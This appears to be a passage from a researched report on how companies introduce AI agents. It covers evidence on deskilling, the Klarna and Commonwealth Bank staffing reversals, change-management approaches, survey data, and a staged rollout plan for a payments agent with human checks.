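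Bainbridge did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Her argument also fits some kinds of oversight better than others. A clerk who is out of practice can hold an invoice until tomorrow and look up the procedure, while a pilot can't put off a decision that long. But the clerk still has to notice that the invoice is odd.

### Finding polyps without AI

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. AI tools can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Researchers can test whether doctors lose skill by comparing how often they find polyps unaided before and after they get used to the tool.

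In a study published in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that the study covered 795 colonoscopies from the three months before and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the mix of patients or the time of year could account for some of the difference.

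A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better or worse than before they had AI. The tool helped these doctors while they had it but had no clear lasting effect on their skill. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

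Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the tool, since it did not help them find more polyps.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the order of the phases was not randomised. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But the study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway.

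A company that uses an agent every day is more like the Polish centres, because its clerks check some payments themselves and rely on the agent for the rest. The clerks may lose more skill than the doctors did, because a doctor with an AI tool still examines the whole bowel, while a clerk under the exception model may not open an ordinary invoice for months.

### Learning something new with AI

Bainbridge was concerned about later operators who never acquire the skill, as well as those who lose it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over half had been programming for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, the library of ready-made code that the tasks required. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

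Participants who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15%. The AI group learned less and saved little time. It took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

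The gap was largest on questions about debugging, finding faults in code and working out why it fails. A person who reviews an agent's code needs that skill more than the ability to write code quickly. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

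| How participants used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find faults and check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
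| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the code scored more than twice as high as the four who just used the code. But two people are far too few to rely on. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn and might have scored well with any tool.

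The experiment measured learning over about an hour, and participants received a flat fee to work as fast as they could. People who needed Trio for their jobs would probably have made more effort to learn it. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because people would have less to do.

Other research is more favourable. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, in which 36.9% described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. Developers also said they had learned new skills with AI and had written down their tacit knowledge to guide it. Supporters of stewardship would hope for these results, but the survey did not test what anyone had learned. People who can do more with AI do not necessarily keep the ability without it. Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin,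 compared AI to an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants because the consultants' new technical abilities disappeared when they lost access to it.

Nobody yet knows how much this matters across whole workplaces. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover many people but don't record what they learn. It concludes that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

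### Two companies that changed course

A company can lose knowledge much faster by dismissing the people who have it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia both cut back on customer service staff and then changed course, though neither gave lost knowledge as the reason.

Klarna stopped hiring for over a year while it developed its use of AI, and in 2024 it announced that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and the result was "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries his interview with Bloomberg, reports that he wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person.

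Klarna's return to hiring people was smaller than many headlines suggested. Its new recruitment scheme had two people working in it at the time, and the company had never stopped using human agents. It still outsourced work to a few thousand of them. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Apart from hiring freelance service agents, the company was still not replacing employees who left.

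Ivanova also quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024. He found that it repeated Klarna's documentation exactly and quickly passed him to a person. It may have done this because it had only the company's written information to work from, or because Klarna had deliberately restricted it.

Klarna's wider cuts have lasted. Its workforce fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026 as the company laid people off and left vacancies unfilled, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. The company lost $26 million in the last quarter of 2025, which he attributed to the upfront costs of rapid growth (CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs*). It then made a profit of $17 million in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue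 per employee was about four times its 2022 level, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. These figures show that a company can cut its staff by more than half and keep growing, but they don't measure how well Klarna checks its AI systems.

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision much sooner. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank told the Finance Sector Union in July 2025 that it would cut 90 roles. A voice bot for incoming calls was to replace 45 of them. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, People Matters reports, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Both claims could be true if the bot was handling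 2,000 calls a week but the number of calls customers made had risen by more than that.

The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, and in August the bank backed down. It apologised to the staff and told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. According to the Australian Financial Review, as reported in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank conceded that workloads had increased.

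The bank had therefore miscounted the people it needed. Its review took three weeks, and the bank let the affected staff stay in their current roles, move to other jobs there or leave, according to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The case shows that staff may know things about the work that managers miss when planning a cut, but the bank changed its mind too quickly for the case to show what happens after experienced people leave.

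### Do 55% of employers regret AI layoffs?

Commentators often support stories like these with the claim that 55% of employers regret layoffs they made because of AI. The claim is also in the title of Alex's post about Jones's context gap audit. The figure appears to come from *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), a press release from Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software.

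The research firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior leaders for Orgvue in February and March 2025. They worked at medium and large organisations in eight countries and territories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Of these leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of that group, 55% (about 21% of everyone surveyed) admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies.

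Orgvue's release does not give the exact question, so a "wrong decision" could mean dismissing the wrong people, handling the process badly or cutting too many jobs. IT Brief UK took it to mean cutting the wrong jobs. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses who replaced workers with AI* reported it as regret, and described the international sample as British.

Orgvue's survey is reasonable evidence that many leaders who cut jobs think they made mistakes. It can't show that the layoffs cost more than they saved, or that the companies lost knowledge they needed. Orgvue also doesn't give a figure for how many companies rehired people. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* makes the stronger claim that around half of companies that replaced employees with AI had to rehire. It attributes this to CNBC but doesn't explain how the companies were counted.

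### Where future stewards come from

A company that has dismissed too many clerks can rehire some, but if it stops training new ones, it can't quickly replace the experience they would have gained. Suppose the garden centres' agent takes over the invoices that new clerks used to match. The current clerks know which suppliers send duplicate bills in January because they once had to sort those bills out. When they retire in ten years, their replacements may have handled only the cases the agent referred to them. Each year, hiring no trainees looks sensible because the agent does their work and the experienced clerks are still there.

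It is less clear whether companies in general are hiring fewer juniors because of AI. Klarna froze most hiring outside engineering from 2023 and relied on AI to absorb the work. According to IBTimes UK, IBM found that a cut in entry-level hiring had led to a shortage of experienced people several years later. IBM is now recruiting more young employees and redesigning junior roles around AI. Amazon's cloud division planned to take on about 11,000 interns and recent graduates in 2026, and its chief executive said it employed more software developers than two years earlier.

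These cases are too few to establish a trend, and announcements like Amazon's are hard to interpret without figures for previous years. A company can also employ more developers while hiring fewer beginners. Even where junior hiring has clearly fallen, AI may not be the main reason. Klarna's valuation dropped from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in about a year when the boom in financial technology ended, so it would have had reason to stop hiring even without a chatbot. To separate the effect of AI from that of financial pressure, researchers would need to compare junior hiring in jobs that AI can do with junior hiring in similar jobs that it can't, at companies under the same financial pressure.

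Keeping people employed doesn't necessarily keep their skills in use. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. According to IBTimes UK, it retrained many of its service staff as interior design advisers instead of dismissing them. This was probably much better for the staff, but an adviser who plans kitchens all day gets little practice at resolving the complaints the chatbot can't handle.

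### Practice, rotation and junior work

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports practice without AI for people learning something new. The colonoscopy studies do not show whether regular practice without AI keeps experienced people skilled, because none of them compared doctors who had such practice with doctors who did not.

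At the garden centres, each clerk could match 20 randomly chosen invoices a day without seeing the agent's answers. At three minutes per invoice, this would take an hour and cost £20 in wages. Comparing the clerk's answers with the agent's would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes. But only 2% of payments are wrong, so a clerk would see a mistake about once every two and a half days. The company should plant old errors in the sample and tell clerks soon afterwards which ones they missed.

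Clerks should also find out which mistakes came from the practice set. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A simulator also cannot include a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies. For a clerk, that could mean practising how to decide whom to ring and which records to compare when an invoice looks strange.

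Some people will use AI even in these exercises, which are meant to be done without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second pilot, about 25% did so despite a warning. Other people may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the plant to manual control.

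A less expensive option is to let juniors use the agent but require them to ask it what it did and why. This is worth trying because people who did so with the chat assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study had high quiz scores. But the study did not assign anyone to work that way, so it did not test whether requiring it would help.

None of these studies tests rotation or reserved junior tasks. The argument for both is that, as Naur thought, people can pass on some knowledge only by working together. A trainee who spends a month with the buyer would open crates, tap pots and hear how the buyer talks to the pottery's owner. A month may be too short to learn much of this, and constant rotation could leave a company with people who know only a little about each department. Permanently reserving some work for trainees would give them longer to learn. The best tasks to reserve are probably those where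 mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, such as small invoices from regular suppliers.

All this costs money now, but the benefit comes years later, and a trained clerk may leave for another employer before then. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings has little reason to pay for it, so the company may have to set aside a separate budget. The company should also have its clerks check a set of invoices unaided before the agent starts work, because otherwise it won't be able to tell later whether their skills have declined.

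## Does the way agents are introduced change the outcome?

A company can finish building an agent and then persuade its staff to accept it, or it can work out with them how the job should be done before deciding what the agent will do. Most advice on change management describes the first approach. The choice can affect what the agent does as well as how staff feel about it.

### Persuading staff or redesigning the work

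The best-known guide to persuasion is by John Kotter of Harvard Business School, who set out eight steps in the 1990s. Leaders create a sense of urgency, recruit influential supporters, form a vision and communicate it. Then they remove obstacles, publicise early successes, build on them and make the new way of working part of the company's culture. ADKAR, a model from the training firm Prosci, describes five stages for the individual employee: awareness of the need for change, desire to take part, knowledge of how to change, ability to do so, and reinforcement afterwards.

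McKinsey's *How to close the agentic adoption gap* applies a similar sequence to agents, from awareness and belief to commitment, new skills and then enforcement through targets and incentives. It criticises one-off training and says leaders can't know where the change will end. It also describes a fear that employees will be blamed for agent mistakes they couldn't control, and calls this fear rational. If it is, giving the clerk time to check a payment and the power to hold it might remove the fear, but a better explanation won't.

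The other approach goes back to a 1951 study of British coal mines by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting coal from their stretch of the seam, and looked after one another. The new longwall method used conveyors and coal-cutting machines, and managers divided the work among dozens of men on three shifts, giving each man one task. If one shift prepared the face badly, the next had to cope with it, and nobody on either shift was responsible for the whole job. Trist and Bamforth linked this division of labour to low output and strain among the miners. Later research by Trist and others described miners who used similar machinery but shared the tasks across shifts and did better. Researchers concluded that a company should design the technology and the organisation of work together, an approach now called sociotechnical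 design.

Suppose the garden centres follow Kotter's steps to introduce their payments agent. The finance director explains how much late payments cost, a respected clerk demonstrates the agent, and everyone learns to use the approval screen. After a month, the company celebrates that every clerk uses it. If a clerk objects that "delivered" doesn't mean anyone has opened the crates, the director may treat this as resistance to overcome. A good director would treat it as an obstacle to remove, which the steps allow, but by then the company has already built the screen.

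Under joint design, the buyer, a clerk, someone from the warehouse and an engineer would start by going through last year's invoices. They would find that the company's work has the same fault as the longwall, because the warehouse records the delivery, the clerk approves the payment and the buyer finds the broken pots. They might decide that the warehouse should record opened crates separately, and that the buyer should release the pottery's payments. The agent would then be easier to build and check. The clerks would still need training, so persuasion would have some use afterwards.

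Bandara and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which people who know the business help engineers throughout an agent's life instead of handing over a list of requirements at the start. They argue that deciding what to automate, and where people should step in, is now harder than writing the software. But joint design takes staff away from their work, and they may defend tasks that the company no longer needs. Ransbotham and colleagues add that the technology may advance during a long redesign, leaving the new process out of date when it starts.

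### An experiment with 515 start-ups

The strongest evidence that the method of introduction matters comes from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard), every firm received access to advanced models, credit to pay for using them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

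The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labour did not change. Both groups had the tools and the training, so these cannot explain the difference. Kim and colleagues attribute it to what they call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where AI is useful in a firm's work.

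The revenue figure may not reflect what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. As a hypothetical example, if ten firms each earned £10,000 and one of them grew to £100,000 while the rest stayed the same, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high, though nine firms would have gained nothing. Some of the firms also started from very little. One went from no revenue to $40,000 and four customers during the ten-week programme.

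The experiment measured use and output, but not the quality of oversight. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, a registry entry that appears to describe the same experiment, lists secondary outcomes such as weekly activities, users, revenue, and the hiring and investment that founders expected, none of which would show whether anyone caught the AI systems' mistakes. The result favours rethinking the work over handing out tools and training alone. Trist and Bamforth's successors recommend this, along with involving the people who do the work. The experiment does not test the second recommendation, because founders often do most of the work themselves in a young start-up.

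### Encouragement, training and trust

Evidence from larger and older employers is mostly about chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development.

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
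|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use was 7% among workers whose employers did nothing and 28% among those whose employers did all three. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, and the pattern held when they controlled for firm size, age and productivity. They still call the pattern descriptive, because employers may encourage chatbots where staff are already keen on them.

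Workers whose employers encouraged use also reported saving more time and doing better work. Those who had training or a company chatbot but no encouragement reported smaller gains. Humlum and Vestergaard think that these employers may have been trying to prevent misuse, and they found that new tasks in ethics and compliance were especially common among workers with training. An accountant who checks every figure a chatbot produces will save less time than one who simply copies the figures, so a workplace with better checks could look less successful if judged by time saved. The survey measured use and self-reported benefits, so it can't show how well anyone checked the chatbot's work.

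In *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a Wharton School review of 197 articles, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) distinguish three things that companies often confuse. Acceptance is an employee's willingness to use AI, adoption is the decision to put it in place, and usage is how much people work with it. Trust is the most frequent predictor of adoption in these studies, and fear of losing one's job is the second most important personal factor. They recommend training and a redesign of whole workflows.

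The review doesn't measure the quality of oversight either, and some of its recommendations for increasing usage could harm oversight. Employees trust a system more if it is accurate and transparent, but also if it is responsive, personal and humanlike. A friendly name and a warm manner don't make a payments agent more accurate, but if they make clerks trust it more, the clerks may open fewer delivery records. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cite research showing that trust also spreads between colleagues, so an enthusiast sent by the company to promote the agent might lead others to trust it too much. Clerks need to know which kinds of payment the agent gets wrong, even if this makes them like it less.

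### Why consultancy surveys are weak evidence

McKinsey claims that successful companies spend three dollars on redesigning processes and five on skills and adoption for every dollar they spend on the technology. It doesn't explain how it got these figures or which companies it counted. Most of its examples are unnamed companies, such as a bank with more than 2,000 "AI champions", and they have no comparison group.

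It also reports that respondents from high-performing companies were three times as likely as others to feel strongly that their leaders were committed to AI projects. Committed leaders may have made those projects succeed, but leaders also tend to show commitment to projects that are already going well. In surveys like this, the same person usually reports both the supposed cause and the result, and the firm that publishes the survey sells help with the supposed cause. These surveys are useful for finding out what managers believe and plan.

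Even careful surveys can measure different things. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of firm-level data, warns that the choice of data set can lead to different conclusions. Some data sets record the invention of AI and others its use, while some record what a company does and others what investors think it does.

McKinsey does make one good criticism, that companies count log-ins, licences and prompts instead of checking whether the work has improved. It recommends measures such as quality, reduced risk and the burden of human review. Its example is Salesforce, which tracks the share of support cases its agents resolve alone and how quickly they resolve them. But an agent that closed cases without solving them would improve both figures, and the company would miss the problem unless it also counted the customers who had to come back.

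### Roles in practice

In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with a chatbot initiative had already taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% at workplaces without one. Of the AI-related tasks that people described, Humlum and Vestergaard classed about 35% as reviewing AI output or ensuring that it complied with rules. They classed another 26% as fitting chatbots into the work, for example by giving a coding assistant examples from the project or writing a policy on how staff may use AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use.

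Google's Team Agent is the best-documented 2026 case of a company using an actual agent. An administrator on each team decided how to use it. Users could not easily inspect the agent's memory, so no one was well placed to act as its steward, and whoever found a mistake had to deal with it. The agent took over some administrative work, but most of the people interviewed were engineers, so the study has little evidence on what their managers stopped doing.

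In a more drastic case from the start-up experiment, a field services firm replaced the work of a dispatcher, a scheduler, a bookkeeper and collections staff with a series of AI modules. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes the effect on the firm's costs, but not who configures the modules or what happens when one sends a technician to the wrong address. Another start-up, without hiring any technical staff, built a system that checks compliance and prices bids. Configuring an agent may therefore no longer require an engineer, but a person who can set one up may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

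Executives interviewed by Ransbotham and colleagues describe dividing work according to risk. At Chevron, a person always reviews the output. Chandra Kapireddy, formerly of Truist Bank, did not think any bank let AI make decisions affecting customers without a person involved, though Truist let some low-risk systems run alone. Moderna merged its technology and human resources departments. These are senior people's accounts of their own companies, but they describe existing arrangements. Bandara and colleagues list unclear ownership of workflows among the obstacles in their own deployments, which suggests that many companies have not decided who is responsible for an agent.

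### Roles in forecasts

Most claims about managers are forecasts. In a survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 45% of respondents at organisations that use agents extensively expect fewer layers of middle management within three years, compared with 30% at organisations with no plans for agents. Of the respondents at extensive users, 43% expect to hire more generalists, 29% expect to hire fewer entry-level employees, and 58% expect changes in who has the right to make decisions. The researchers infer that managers will spend less time passing on information and more time coordinating teams of people and agents. They suggest that companies create a human resources function for agents, to test, evaluate, retrain and retire them.

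Extensive users know more about agents than other respondents, but they are also more enthusiastic and have more reason to predict that their investment will change things. Nobody has yet compared what managers did before and after these companies adopted agents.

The forecast also leaves out middle managers' memory of past decisions. A manager who used to pass on information may be the only person who remembers why a department went back to its old courier, and would be an obvious choice of steward. At the garden centres, the clerks' supervisor might stop handing out invoices each morning and spend that hour on the rules, the planted errors and the payments on hold. A company may conclude that it no longer needs the manager once an agent passes on the information. It should decide whether to give the manager this new work before it removes the post.

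### Five steps for the payments agent

The company can put off choosing between approval and exceptions. It could start with the agent only watching, then give it more to do on each type of payment as it passes tests for that type, much as some users of Google's agent wanted.

| Step | What the agent does | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Proposes payments that nobody acts on, while clerks work as before | The agent makes no more mistakes than the clerks | Reasoning |
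| Draft only | Prepares payments, which a clerk checks and enters | No more wrong payments go out than before | Evidence that people sometimes check advice badly; reasoning for the step |
| Act with approval | Pays once a clerk approves | Clerks stop a set share of planted errors | Evidence for the test, from airports; reasoning for the threshold |
| Act with exceptions | Pays alone and refers some cases | Fewer mistakes get through than under approval | Evidence that companies can run it; reasoning on when it is safe |
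| Step back | Returns to an earlier step | Mistakes pass a limit set in advance | Reasoning |

No study in this field has compared a staged introduction with an immediate one, so the sequence as a whole rests on reasoning.

The advantage of observation over the later steps is that people still make decisions without the agent's advice. When the pottery's next invoice arrives, the agent proposes paying it, but the buyer holds it. Someone asks why, and the company learns about the cracked pots before the agent has paid for any. This works only if the buyer's hold appears in the records and someone has time to investigate the differences.

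The company also needs enough cases of each type of payment. If the agent's true error rate on one type is p, the chance that it gets n payments right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting 300 right is about 5%, so after 300 payments without a mistake, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, after n payments without a mistake, the rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. Routine invoices from regular suppliers would reach 300 within a day or two. If the company receives only two changes of supplier bank details a week, payments to changed accounts would take nearly three years to reach 300, so a person should go on approving them.

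At the draft step, the agent has no access to the bank, so even a clerk who isn't paying attention has to enter each payment, though the clerk may just copy the draft. The company should count the wrong payments that go out before the agent arrives and compare that number with the count afterwards.

Yalcinkaya and Bidwell describe a proposal by Gupta and Garg for moving agents from human approval towards more autonomy. The agent records the information it used, the policies it checked, any exceptions granted and who approved the result. Auditors can examine these records to see why each decision was allowed, and the agent can use them as precedents. But if clerks have been approving payments without checking them, the records will contain thousands of approvals that seem to prove the agent deserves more freedom. Organisations can guard against this by planting errors to test whether the clerks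 catch them.

For the last step, the company needs a trigger for returning to approval. In the earlier example of the exception model, five of the 900 payments that went straight through each day were wrong, and the reviewer had time to check 40 of the 900. That makes 200 checks a week, which would normally find about one mistake. Suppose the company returns to approval whenever a week's checks find four or more mistakes. If nothing has changed, this will happen by chance about once every 38 weeks. If the share of wrong payments rises to 2%, there is about a 57% chance each week that the checks will set off the trigger, so the company will probably notice within two weeks. The checks will still miss any mistake the reviewer can't recognise.

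The trigger for withdrawing an agent should be mistakes or harm, such as a rise in wrong payments, rather than low output in the first month. People often work more slowly while they learn a new system. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some Danish employers may be going through such a slowdown, having paid for training and integration before seeing the benefits.

A company also needs enough staff to return to approving payments. Carefully approving 1,000 payments a day takes about seven reviewers, and a company that has dismissed them can't resume quickly. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its job cuts within weeks because the staff were still there. The garden centres should keep enough trained clerks until the exception model has run through at least one Christmas.

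### The cost of caution

Caution also has disadvantages. The start-ups that searched more widely for uses of AI earned more within weeks, and a competitor that waited a year to be certain might have lost customers permanently. McKinsey argues that the companies that learn fastest will do best, and some things about an agent can be learned only in real use. Waiting also prolongs the mistakes of the people the agent would replace. If the clerks send 30 wrong payments a day and the agent with one hurried reviewer would send 14, each extra day of observation means 16 more wrong payments.

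The garden centres can work out whether it is worth delaying the move to the exception model. Full approval by seven reviewers costs £900 a day more than the exception model and stops 4.5 more wrong payments a day. Keeping full approval for another 60 working days costs an extra £54,000 and stops 270 more wrong payments. If a wrong payment costs the company £950 on average, the delay saves £256,500 and is well worth it. If a wrong payment costs £50, the delay saves only £13,500, which is less than the extra cost. If only one hurried clerk does the approving, full approval lets more mistakes through than the exception model would.

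There is less evidence that waiting costs ordinary employers money. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers who used chatbots, and could rule out an average effect above 2%. They also found no difference in how employment or wage bills changed between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. Profits could still have risen without affecting wages, and agents may bring larger gains than the chatbots of 2024 did.

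The start-up experiment is also a weaker argument for haste than it first appears, because it didn't vary how closely anyone supervised the results. The successful firms looked for uses across more of their work, and a company can do that while still being strict about what an agent may do alone. The garden centres could let agents observe payments, stock orders and customer complaints at the same time, and give the first real authority to whichever one passes its tests.
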